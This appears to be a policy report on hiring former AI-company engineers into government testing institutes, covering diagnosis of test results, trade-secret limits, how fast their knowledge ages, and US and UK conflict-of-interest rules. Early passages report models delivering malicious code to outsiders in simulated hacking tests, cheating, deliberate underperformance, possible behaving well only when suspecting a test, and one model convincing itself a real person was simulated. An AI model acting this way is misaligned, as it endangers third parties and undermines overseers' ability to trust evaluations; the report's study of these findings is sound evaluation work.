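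The researchers also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, but Mythos 5.1 did so in only 0.3% and Opus 5.5 never did. Better training could explain the improvement in Anthropic's models, or the newer ones may have behaved well because they suspected that their alignment was being tested. They raised that possibility far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

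Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as AISI's analysis. The two organisations agreed about the behaviour, but XenoSpectrum noted that Anthropic suggested better alignment training might have contributed to the improvement, while AISI couldn't rule out test awareness. Anthropic's explanation was tentative even though it has the training records. Access to those records may be necessary for finding the cause, but it isn't always enough.

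The most convincing evidence would come from training two versions of a model that differ in one factor, such as how strongly the training rewards finishing a task, and giving both the same test. A company can do this with a small model, or by repeating only the last stage of training. AISI can't do it with Mythos 5. A recruit who had trained similar models could save time by suggesting which factors to suspect, but Anthropic would still have to run the experiment.

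AISI's comparisons across models can't replace that experiment. In its study of cheating, more capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often. AISI reasonably inferred that the details of each company's training must matter a great deal, but the study doesn't identify which details.

UK AISI studies the effects of training when it has access to the training process. *Updates on AISI's work* lists an October 2026 study that tested whether removing dangerous material from the training data of freely downloadable biological models works as a safeguard. The study found the method effective, though further training might undo it. In 2025 AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on how easily an attacker could corrupt a model by planting material in its training data. So the institute's staff can do research on training, but they mainly lack the access to do it on the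 leading models.

### How much did former company staff add?

AISI's results depend on its people, its access to models, its computing power and the companies' cooperation, so the results can't show how much the former company staff contributed.

Access clearly affected what AISI could diagnose. In its July study of cheating, AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of models' reasoning because it didn't have full access to that reasoning. By October, Järviniemi and colleagues had full access to the reasoning of every model they analysed, including GPT-5.5, so the institute could answer a question about that model that it couldn't have answered in the summer. It didn't need to change its staff to do this.

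What an institute can diagnose also depends on its computing power. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (units of text that a model reads or writes) for each attempt at the 32-step attack, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. An equally skilled institute with enough computing power for only a tenth as many tokens would have found the model less capable.

The companies also helped in other ways. OpenAI supplied the requests for the GPT-5.5 test. Anthropic exchanged findings with AISI about the July incident, and the two agreed which researchers could see the full transcripts and which could see only redacted ones. AISI ran its simulations with its own version of Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic built and publicly released. Company know-how can evidently reach a government institute through software as well as recruits.

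Published work is also a selective record. According to The New York Times, AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. That private research may include its best diagnoses and its worst mistakes.

First-hand statements about the value of company experience are hard to find. UK AISI's home page mentions senior former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it is a recruitment pitch that lists them alongside funding, computing resources and priority access to models. Geoffrey Irving's essay about joining AISI is mostly about the influence he hoped to have. Davies, who apparently never worked at an AI company, co-authored the Mythos 5 investigation. Company experience therefore doesn't seem essential for careful experiments, though he may have learned a lot from colleagues who have it.

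A fair comparison would give testers with and without company experience the same models, access, computing power and time. AISI has already compared ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform by using an auditing game, in which one team plants a hidden problem and another team has to find it. To compare people instead, the organisers could plant a variety of faults, including a time limit in the test software, a mismatched tool format, trained refusals and deliberate underperformance, and score each tester on correct diagnoses, false alarms and speed. Models that anyone can download would work well because no company would need to give permission.

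Testing whether company experience improves diagnosis would take a fairly large sample. If testers with company experience diagnosed 70% of faults correctly and others 50%, a study would need about 90 diagnoses from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Ten testers per group could diagnose nine faults each, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so in practice the study would need more. The groups should also have similar technical ability, because companies hire selectively and their former staff might have done better anyway. A third group with no company experience but a good checklist and transcript-reading software would show how much of any advantage an institute could get without recruiting from companies.

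### What a recruit may lawfully pass on

Former employees of an AI company also can't tell an institute everything they know. Confidentiality agreements usually continue after a job ends, and they often cover unpublished information that wouldn't count as a trade secret. Someone on leave or secondment is still an employee and usually owes the company a duty of loyalty as well.

Trade-secret law applies even without a contract. American law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Companies have been able to sue over violations in federal court since the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and Britain adopted a similar definition in 2018. A company's mix of training data would normally qualify, as would the design of the rewards that shape a model's behaviour. Knowledge of what didn't work can also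 be a trade secret, because it lets a competitor avoid repeating failed experiments.

People can generally take their skill and experience with them, however. England's Court of Appeal distinguished these from an employer's secrets in 1986 in *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler*, a case about a sales manager who left a poultry company and started a competitor. American courts draw a similar distinction. A recruit who sees transcripts breaking off at the same length and suspects a limit in the test software is using general skill, while one who tells colleagues how a former employer trained its model to refuse requests is probably disclosing a secret.

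Many useful remarks are hard to classify as either general expertise or a company's confidential information. For example, engineers at several companies would have learned that models often fail when the test uses different tools from the ones in training. But if only one company's models fail in this way, the remark reveals something about that company. An engineer in doubt will probably say nothing, and the institute may never learn about the problem.

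The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets that they learn through their official work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. At CAISI, the Act protects a company that submits an unreleased model from an official who might describe it to a competitor. It doesn't cover what recruits learned in earlier jobs, which is a matter for their old contracts and ordinary trade-secret law. Congress extended the Act to company employees seconded to agencies under an older exchange programme for information technology staff.

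A company can also permit its staff to share confidential information. Anthropic signed an agreement that lets its staff share such information with METR, so that METR could review Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. A similar agreement could let a secondee at AISI discuss specified parts of the company's training. Without permission, the 2016 Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an American federal, state or local official, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That would help a whistleblower, but it wouldn't cover routine advice about why a model got a low score. It also wouldn't cover disclosures to AISI, because AISI is part of a foreign government.

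Recruits can also help an institute decide what to ask. Someone who has trained models knows which records a company is likely to keep and can recognise an evasive answer. A very specific question can reveal a secret, so it is safer to ask every company the same questions, such as how its training rewards task completion and whether it has tested the effect of changing that.

The legal limits therefore matter most for explanations that depend on how a particular company trained its model, because the recruit who knows most about that training has probably promised not to discuss it. Detecting failures and judging results are least affected, since they mostly call for general skill.

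## How long does company experience stay current?

Nobody has measured how quickly engineers' knowledge goes out of date after they leave an AI company. That would mean giving former employees the same diagnostic tasks at intervals and comparing their results with those of colleagues who stayed, and neither the institutes nor the companies have published such a study. The available indirect evidence comes from what companies do to keep departing staff away from rivals, how fast the models change, and how technical skills lose value in other careers.

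### Garden leave and non-competes

A non-compete clause bars someone from joining a rival for a set time after leaving a job. Garden leave is a paid period after resignation in which a person may not work for anyone else. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind used non-competes to keep staff from joining companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft for months, and put some senior researchers on garden leave for a year. Google defended the practice as standard. Business Today (2025) reported that six-month restrictions were common, and quoted a former employee who called a year's wait "forever in AI".

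The length of these restrictions is a rough sign of how long a company thinks its researchers' knowledge is worth protecting, but it doesn't give a rate of decay, because the same length fits many different rates. Suppose a company keeps a departed researcher on paid garden leave until a month of secrecy is worth no more than a month's salary, and that this takes 12 months. If a month of secrecy was worth twice the monthly salary at the start, its value halved once in that year. If it was worth eight times the salary, its value halved every four months. If it was worth only 1.4 times the salary, its value would take about 24 months to halve.

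Besides protecting secrets, the payment keeps a talented person from working for a rival and may discourage colleagues from resigning. But English courts enforce such restrictions only as far as a business reasonably needs them, so a company may not get as long a period as it wants.

A non-compete normally covers only competitors, so it wouldn't usually stop a researcher from leaving DeepMind for AISI. Garden leave covers every employer, so the same researcher could have to wait months to start unless DeepMind waived the leave. A secondee hasn't resigned, so garden leave doesn't apply and they can start with current knowledge.

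British law on non-competes may soon change. On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced legislation to stop them from being a "drag on innovation" (Crane, 2026, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*). The announcement followed a campaign by technology founders against non-competes and long notice periods (Tech.eu, 2026, *UK to ban non-compete clauses, marking boon for startup and scaleups*). Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, had published an open letter, signed by 20 founders, that also called for an end to garden leave. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would look at other restrictions such as long notice periods, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*). The autumn Budget then gave employers little clarity about the plans, lawyers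 told Law360 (*Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*).

A ban limited to non-competes would do little for AISI, since non-competes rarely stop anyone from joining it. It could even slow recruitment. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects firms to respond with more garden leave, which does keep people out of government.

California doesn't enforce non-competes, so engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic can usually change jobs without this kind of wait. Companies there can still sue to protect trade secrets, and Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* describes growing use of such lawsuits against competitors and former employees. Someone who joins CAISI from OpenAI or Anthropic may therefore have more current knowledge than a recruit from DeepMind, but be just as reluctant to share it.

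### How quickly other developers catch up

Another clue to how long company experience stays current is the gap between closed models, which only their developers can run, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this gap by finding the first public closed model that had matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

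Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its general index of capability. Barry puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity, which matters more to the testing institutes (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate, because developers can tune a model to a public test.

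These figures suggest that a company's lead lasts somewhere between three and ten months. They are weaker evidence of how long an engineer's knowledge lasts, because catching up depends on chips, money, published research and how much a developer can learn from a rival's outputs. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case their staff know about more advanced methods than the public scores suggest.

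Knowledge can also remain useful after it stops being exclusive. If every developer learns that a certain kind of training makes models give up early on long tasks, the company that discovered this loses an advantage, but a tester who knows it can still diagnose the problem. A short gap between closed and open-weight models does weaken the case for recruiting in one respect. If an open-weight model performs as well as a closed one from three months earlier, an institute can study the open model's internals without anyone's permission and learn some of the same lessons.

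### How quickly the models improve

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster.

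The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), so it doesn't show that an engineer's knowledge now ages seven times faster. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

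An engineer who left OpenAI soon after GPT-4 would, by the end of 2025, have missed the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and fail in ways that GPT-4 didn't. OpenAI's loss would not have shown how much they had missed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart.

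Company experience can also be more current than it seems. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that the jump in early 2026 came from OpenAI applying two years of accumulated research at once, after failing to scale up pretraining earlier. If so, an engineer who left in mid-2025 may already have known many of the methods behind a model released in 2026. Broader capability indices don't show the same jump. METR suggests this is because models differ in how well they use extra output, so a better-pretrained model doesn't always score proportionately higher, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

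In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public recipes and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, so efficiency doubled roughly every 13 months. At that rate, someone using a year-old approach would need nearly twice the computing power to get the same result.

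That figure measures how fast the methods age, on small models and fairly easy tests. It doesn't mean that a tester who knows last year's training methods is only half as good at reading this year's transcripts. The study does suggest that knowledge of data may go out of date faster than knowledge of model design, since improvements in data alone doubled efficiency about every 20 months, while improvements in design took about 38 months.

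### Evidence from other careers

The economists David Deming and Kadeem Noray used data on earnings and online job advertisements to show that American graduates in applied subjects such as engineering and computer science earn more than other graduates at first, but that this advantage shrinks by more than half in the first ten years of work. They attribute much of the decline to employers in these fields continually asking for new skills, which makes older skills less valuable.

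A decade is much longer than a two-year posting, but the result covers whole occupations, many of which change much more slowly than AI research. It also measures pay relative to other graduates, and that premium can shrink because other people learn on the job or because engineers move into management, even if nobody's skills have become less useful.

Hoenen and Kolympiris's study of newly hired professors suggests a faster decline. Those who joined a department a year after a rotator's return soon won little more than half as much grant money as those who joined in the year of the return, which would match a halving time of about 13 months. These figures cover all their grant money, and the part owed to the rotator may have shrunk faster. The decline may also have had causes other than stale knowledge.

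This figure and the one from Patel and Han are both about 13 months, but that is a coincidence because they measure very different things. They make a year a reasonable starting guess for how long experience at an AI company stays current, though the true figure could be much shorter or longer.

### What fades and what lasts

Some of a company engineer's knowledge goes out of date faster than the rest. Details of current training runs, internal tools and colleagues' unfinished projects are probably out of date within months, and so is a sense of which results are surprising. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. An engineer who had been away for that time might see such a result and wrongly suspect cheating.

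The habit of reading test results sceptically should last much longer, because tests still go wrong in familiar ways. In its October 2026 reviews, Epoch AI rated only one of eight benchmarks "Verified". It found three flawed and had too little information to judge the other four.

The invented example of a model that solved 14 of 100 security tasks shows how the two kinds of knowledge combine. An engineer who left two years ago would still notice that 30 transcripts stopped at the same length and attribute this to the test software. They would also know to look for disguised refusals, but might miss some because the model's stock phrases had changed. They would suspect that the model had learned to use different tools but couldn't guess which ones. They would be least useful in judging whether the remaining 20 failures were normal for a model of that generation, because that takes recent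 experience with similar models.

Old experience can also mislead. To finish its task, Mythos 5 persuaded itself that a real person was simulated. An engineer who had worked only on chatbots would have had little reason to look for this behavior. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so even the durable skill of checking tests needs new examples.

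### A simple model of fading knowledge

Nobody knows how quickly company knowledge goes out of date, but a rough calculation can illustrate how much the rate matters. Suppose a recruit's company knowledge loses half its value every *h* months. The share of value left after *t* months is 2^(−t/h), so at the end of a stay of *T* months it is 2^(−T/h). The average over the stay is (1 − 2^(−T/h)) / ((T/h) × ln 2), where ln 2 is about 0.69.

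If the knowledge halves every 12 months, a quarter is left at the end of a two-year posting. The average over the posting is 0.75 / (2 × 0.69), or 54%. Six months of garden leave beforehand would cut every figure by 29%, because only 71% of the knowledge would be left on the first day.

| Halving time | Left after 24 months | Average over 24 months | Average after 6 months of garden leave |
|---|---|---|---|
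| 6 months | 6% | 34% | 17% |
| 12 months | 25% | 54% | 38% |
| 24 months | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| 10 years | 87% | 93% | 90% |

The last row roughly matches the decade in Deming and Noray's study. If AI knowledge aged that slowly, governments could ignore the problem. If it aged at the fastest rate in the table, an institute that hired someone after six months of garden leave would get about a sixth of the value it expected.

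Paul Christiano joined the US institute about three years after leaving OpenAI. If inside knowledge halves every 12 months, he would have had an eighth of his left. The biggest flaw in this calculation is probably that it ignores what people learn after they leave. Christiano spent part of those three years running an organisation that tested companies' models from outside, and a good tester at AISI sees new models from several companies before the public does.

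The model also treats all knowledge as perishable. If instead half of an engineer's knowledge lasted indefinitely and the other half halved every six months, 53% of the total would be left after two years, and the average over the stay would be 67%. The engineer would be useful for years, but would by then have lost nearly all the knowledge that someone without a company background couldn't supply.

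Past rates of change may also be a poor guide. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. If AI systems do more of the research, methods could change faster. Company engineers might also bring less hands-on experience, because they would spend more time supervising those systems.

### Shorter stays

If knowledge fades quickly, shorter postings look attractive, but newcomers need time to learn the institute's tools and security rules. Suppose that a recruit does nothing useful for the first three months and works at full speed afterwards, with knowledge fading throughout. Dividing the useful work by the full length of the stay gives these averages:

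| Halving time | 6-month stay | 12-month stay | 18-month stay | 24-month stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 30% | 33% | 28% | 23% |
| 12 months | 39% | 49% | 47% | 43% |
| 24 months | 44% | 61% | 62% | 60% |

Six months is too short unless knowledge fades very fast, because induction takes up half the stay. Beyond a year the differences are small, except in the top row. At the middle rate, an 18-month stay scores only two points lower than a 12-month stay, and permanent staff probably need 18 months or more to learn much from a newcomer. The case for a longer stay, which gives staff time to learn, therefore seems stronger than the case for a shorter one, which keeps the newcomer's knowledge fresher.

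Delays in hiring make short stays even less attractive. If the post is empty for six months between recruits, with a halving time of 12 months, the institute gets an average of 33% from one-year stays, 35% from 18-month stays and 34% from two-year stays. An institute can avoid the gap by clearing each replacement before the previous person leaves.

When a recruit has to wait for a security clearance, where they wait matters as much as how long. Someone who keeps working at the company stays current because they are still learning. Someone who has already resigned becomes less current every month, and so does a recruit who starts the government job but can't join classified tests until the clearance arrives. Leave and secondment therefore have an advantage over ordinary hiring, provided that the company is flexible about when the person leaves.

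### Refreshing knowledge during a posting

An institute could also keep longer-serving people current by sending them on visits to companies. If the share of an engineer's company knowledge that is still current halves every 12 months, and each visit restores half of what has been lost, one visit halfway through a two-year stay would raise the average share from 54% to 63%. Visits at six, 12 and 18 months would raise it to 73%, and the engineer would finish with 55% instead of the 25% left without visits. The National Science Foundation pays for its rotators' trips home partly for this reason, though rotators return to their own research rather than to study a product they are about to judge.

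Companies would have to show visitors something new, and a recent example suggests that they sometimes will. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside researchers saw internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's work. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version. METR's staff still knew what they had seen, and a government institute that keeps much of its work private would lose less from such redactions than METR did. Even with access, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were still very uncertain about much of the redacted evidence, which had several plausible interpretations.

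A visit to a former employer also renews the personal ties that make outsiders doubt a tester's independence. Sending engineers to a company other than their former employer would reduce that problem, but that company has little reason to show its methods to someone who may return to a competitor.

Joint testing is easier to arrange. Company engineers and government testers could compare their separate diagnoses of a new model, much as a secondee and a permanent partner would. AISI and Anthropic did something similar after the July 2026 incident, exchanging findings while producing separate analyses. Each session would update the permanent staff as well as the recruit, and nobody would have to change jobs. Joint testing would teach them much less about how the company trained the model, so visits would still be the better way to refresh an engineer's knowledge of training.

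## What conflict-of-interest rules apply while they serve?

People with recent knowledge of an AI company usually own shares in it, and those on leave or secondment are still its employees. American law deals with these ties mainly through two criminal statutes and a set of conduct rules. British departments rely more on declarations of interest and on terms they negotiate with each person. Both countries usually keep officials away from work involving the company they have ties to, which keeps model testers away from the models they know best.

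### Matters that affect one's own finances

Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for executive-branch employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter when they know they have a financial interest in it. A particular matter, such as a contract or an investigation, focuses on specific people or companies, or on a small, identifiable group of them. Giving advice counts as taking part, so the ban can apply to a tester who only drafts findings and leaves the decision to someone else.

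The statute also treats the interests of some other people and organisations as the official's own, including those of a spouse, a minor child, any employer, and anyone with whom the official has arranged a future job. The Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024) explains that an outside employer's interests count whether or not the job is paid. An engineer on unpaid leave from an AI company therefore has a conflict even if she owns none of its shares or sells those she has. An engineer who resigns with a firm promise of being rehired is in much the same position.

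The official who made the appointment can waive the ban by deciding, in writing and in advance, that the interest is too small to affect the person's integrity. The public can ask for a copy of that waiver. For people who serve part-time on federal advisory committees, the appointing official can instead waive the ban by certifying that the government's need for them outweighs the conflict.

The Office of Government Ethics also exempts some interests by regulation, such as holdings of up to $15,000 in a publicly traded company that is a party to the matter. Another exemption lets people on leave from a university work on general matters that affect their university along with many others. Company employees on leave have no equivalent exemption, so a professor posted to the National Science Foundation has somewhat more freedom than a Tech Force manager.

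### Pay from outside

Section 209 prohibits anyone except the government from paying federal employees for their government work. Both the company that pays and the employee who accepts commit an offence.

The U.S. Code exempts special government employees and people who serve without pay from its ban on outside pay for government work. It also lets officials stay in a former employer's genuine pension, health or stock bonus plan. A further exemption covers company staff on the information technology exchange that Congress created in 2002, but agencies had only five years to start those assignments. A separate law lets companies keep paying their staff on the Defense Department's exchange.

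If a company pays a departing employee more than $10,000 outside its usual pay and benefit plans because the person is joining the government, the new official may have to stay out of matters involving the company for two years.

### The one-year rule about former employers

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personal and business relationships* sets out an impartiality rule that applies even to officials who have resigned from a company and sold all their holdings in it. For a year after leaving, they should stay out of any matter to which the company is a party if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless their agency authorises them to take part. In an example from USDA's *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties*, an employee who left a bidder two months ago and moved their pension savings elsewhere still may not recommend who wins the contract.

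The agency can authorise the official to take part if the government's interest in their participation outweighs the doubts about fairness. It may consider how sensitive the matter is, how much discretion the official would have, and how hard it would be to reassign the work, but not the official's reputation for honesty. The difficulty of reassigning work can make it easier to authorise a tester with rare skills.

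In one of the rule's examples, a new employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission recently worked for a brokerage that is under investigation for insider trading. The agency may have to keep the employee off the investigation but could let them review one of the brokerage's routine filings. A pre-deployment test is somewhere in between, because it isn't an accusation of wrongdoing but involves much more judgement than reviewing a routine filing.

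In another example, closer to model testing, a Defense Department employee leads the testing of a new jet engine made by a division that the employee's lifelong best friend runs. The rule's list of relationships doesn't include friendship, but the employee could still reasonably conclude that people would doubt the test. Many company engineers have friends on the teams whose models they would be testing, and those friendships don't end after a year.

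Collin Burns had reportedly given up his Anthropic shares before his brief time at CAISI, but he would still have needed authorisation to help test an Anthropic model during his first year. Political appointees under President Biden signed a pledge that extended this one-year recusal period to two years, but President Trump revoked the order that required the pledge in January 2025.

### Tax relief for officials who have to sell

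Selling shares to meet these rules can create a large tax bill. Section 1043 of the tax code lets officials postpone it. They must get a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics before selling, then put the proceeds into US government securities or diversified funds within 60 days of the sale. They pay tax on the gain only when they sell those investments.

Suppose an engineer has shares worth $500,000 that were worth $200,000 when she received them. At a 20% tax rate, the certificate would postpone a $60,000 bill. It doesn't help with restricted stock units that haven't vested, because she can't sell those and can only keep them or give them up.

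### Who has to follow which rule

Most of the ethics rules apply to part-time special government employees, sometimes in a weaker form, according to the Justice Department's *Summary of Government Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* (2006). The biggest difference is that a company may keep paying them. They still may not work on government matters that affect their own financial interests. An AI company could therefore pay an engineer's full salary while she spent 100 days a year at CAISI, but she could not work on the company's models there.

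| Rule | Regular employees, including Tech Force managers on leave | Special government employees | Staff on detail from universities and non-profits | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 208, own finances | Yes | Yes, with an extra waiver for advisory committees | Yes | Generally no |
| Section 209, outside pay | Yes | No | Yes, but the lender may keep paying them | Generally no |
| One-year impartiality rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Generally no |
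| Tax relief on forced sales | Yes | No | Unclear | No |

Contractors fall outside most executive-branch ethics rules because they aren't federal employees, according to Open Casebook's *Regulatory Design*. An agency has to write any restrictions into their contracts. NIST's guest researchers are probably in a similar position, so the terms of their agreements with NIST matter more.

### The opinion on Tech Force shares

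Tech Force managers on leave from their companies would normally hold restricted stock units that kept vesting while they worked for the government. OPM asked the Justice Department whether the vesting amounted to outside pay for government work, and the department published its answer on 3 March 2026.

OPM asked the department to consider an imaginary employer, Company A, based on OPM's conversations with several real ones. Company A is a large, publicly traded technology firm with a diversified business and several federal contracts, including one with the agency where its employee will work. In December 2024 it awarded the employee restricted stock units that vest every quarter for three years, on the sole condition that he stays employed. In January 2026 he begins 12 months of unpaid leave to work for the agency, and the units continue to vest.

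If the award was worth $600,000, each of the 12 instalments would be worth $50,000, and the employee would receive four of them, or $200,000, during the year in government. That is the top of the salary range reported for the Tech Force, so the employee could receive at least as much from the company as from the government.

The Justice Department looked for an "intentional, direct link" between the shares and the government work, using six factors from its earlier opinions:

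1. **Dealings between company and agency.** Company A has a contract with the agency, but the department thought it unlikely to be a large one for either side.
2. **Influence.** The employee would work on separate technology projects outside policymaking and would stay out of matters affecting Company A, so he could do little for it.
3. **Stated intent.** The companies would confirm that they weren't paying for government service. The department gave this little weight, because hardly any company would admit to doing so.
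4. **Other motives.** Companies award these units to reward past work and to discourage people from leaving.
5. **Treatment of other staff.** Company A also grants leave for reasons unrelated to government, and the units vest then too.
6. **Basis of payment.** The company had fixed the amounts and dates more than a year before the employee joined the government.

The department concluded that letting the units vest would not generally break the law. It relied on its earlier approval of a Stanford University policy that let faculty keep their discounted mortgages while on leave for government service. In 1976 it had also allowed White House Fellows to count their fellowship year towards longer holidays at their old firms, but it admitted that shares were a less clear-cut case.

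### The opinion's limits

The opinion settles less than its headline suggests, and several of the gaps matter for AI testing.

When the department decided that the employee would have little influence, it assumed, as OPM had asked, that the employee would be recused. It therefore didn't examine whether an agency could make recusal work in practice, or what the agency would lose as a result.

The opinion also covers only non-policymaking posts and ordinary share awards at large companies. The department declined to consider executives, whose pay is more complicated, or start-ups, which may use shares to save on salaries rather than to retain staff. OPM had described its target recruits as young and relatively inexperienced, so a senior researcher with individually negotiated pay would need separate advice.

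A company that gave an employee a discretionary award and then nominated them for government service might seem to be paying for that service. The department advised OPM to tell companies to make any discretionary awards before deciding on nominations. It also warned that new awards during the posting could be unlawful, and that staff on government leave shouldn't get better benefits than colleagues on comparable leave. For example, Company A's health insurance for staff on "civic leave" might be a problem if people on leave for other jobs didn't get it.

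Company A isn't much like a company whose main business is AI models, and the hypothetical agency isn't much like CAISI. The department said that a contract might cause concern if the agency was small and had committed a lot of money to it. CAISI's agreements are about testing rather than purchasing, but it is small and deals constantly with a handful of AI companies. The department suggested that a company with unusually close links to an agency might choose not to grant leave for work there, although the law wouldn't require this. CAISI would be an obvious agency to consider for that precaution.

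### Arguments over the opinion

OPM's director, Scott Kupor, argued that almost anyone the Tech Force wanted to recruit from industry would have unvested shares. He wrote that making them forfeit the shares would be unworkable and that restructuring the awards would be complicated. Kupor stressed that the opinion binds the whole executive branch and applies to other programmes in similar circumstances, such as one that recruits aerospace engineers for NASA.

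His argument is strongest on fairness. The employee earned the award before government service came up, and losing it would be a heavy penalty for taking a public job. But the units vest only if the person remains employed. A company unhappy with an official's work could end the vesting by dismissing them, or give them a worse job when they came back. The lawyer Michael Fallings asked Nextgov/FCW, "Who is that employee more loyal to".

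Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, thought the greater danger lay in section 208, which the opinion barely discussed. He said the Bush administration would have rejected an arrangement in which someone with AI shares advised the government on AI, and he didn't want ethics lawyers to have to "babysit" such people. His concern applies especially to model testing, because almost all of a tester's work involves one AI company or another.

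In *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026), Kupor accepts "some modicum of risk" in return for people with different experience, and says that OPM would not, for example, let former company staff make procurement decisions. That safeguard is sensible for ordinary technology projects but would be little use at CAISI, where the most sensitive decisions are about what a model can do and what to tell the government about it.

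In August 2026 the watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) asked OPM's inspector general to examine Kupor's stake in Robinhood, a Tech Force partner that he had promoted (*Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor's financial conflicts of interest*, 2026). He had reported selling at least $1.7 million of its stock in June. CREW also said it was unclear what safeguards Tech Force had put in place. A complaint doesn't show that he broke the law, but the episode suggests that an agency can't take recusal for granted, as the Justice Department was asked to do.

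### Britain's rules

Britain has no close equivalent of section 208. Secondees, like other civil servants, must follow the Civil Service Code, which forbids them to use their position or official information to further their own private interests or those of others, including the company that lent them. The Civil Service Management Code also requires staff to declare any shares or business interests, their own or their immediate family's, that they could benefit through their official work. They must follow their department's instructions on keeping, selling or managing these holdings.

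AISI has worked under its parent department's conflict-of-interest rules. Munby (2023), then the department's permanent secretary (its most senior official), told a House of Lords committee that the taskforce that became AISI had the same conflict procedures as the rest of the department. Other government AI units seem to work similarly. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of interest declaration and appointment process of Suzanne Ashman* states that she stays out of decisions that touch on her personal or financial interests, under terms agreed with the permanent secretary.

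This gives a British department much more room than an American agency. If the department judged the risk acceptable, it could let a secondee explain an odd result from her own company's model while a colleague wrote the findings. In the US, that explanation could count as taking part. The drawback of the British approach is that outsiders have to trust the department's judgement, often without seeing the terms.

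### Ian Hogarth's agreement

The best-documented British case is AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, who signed an agreement with Munby that took effect on 14 June 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) sets out the agreement's main terms.

He could not hold investments directly related to the institute's work. The department decided that four of his holdings fell within that scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three and kept a holding in Stability AI, but arranged to receive no personal gain from it. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company that the department considered out of scope.

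The sale price was the shares' value in June 2023, when Hogarth became chair, regardless of their value when he sold them. For example, a hypothetical holding worth £1 million in June 2023 might be worth £3 million at the time of sale. The seller would receive £1 million and the buyer would gain the other £2 million. Hogarth therefore couldn't profit from any rise in the shares' value after he took the job, including any rise that the institute's work helped to cause. The published summary doesn't identify the buyers, who could have made large gains under this rule.

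Hogarth also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest and not to share non-public information from the role with his outside interests. He remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm, but withdrew from its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope. He gave up any direct economic interest in those companies, except as a passive minority investor in a fund.

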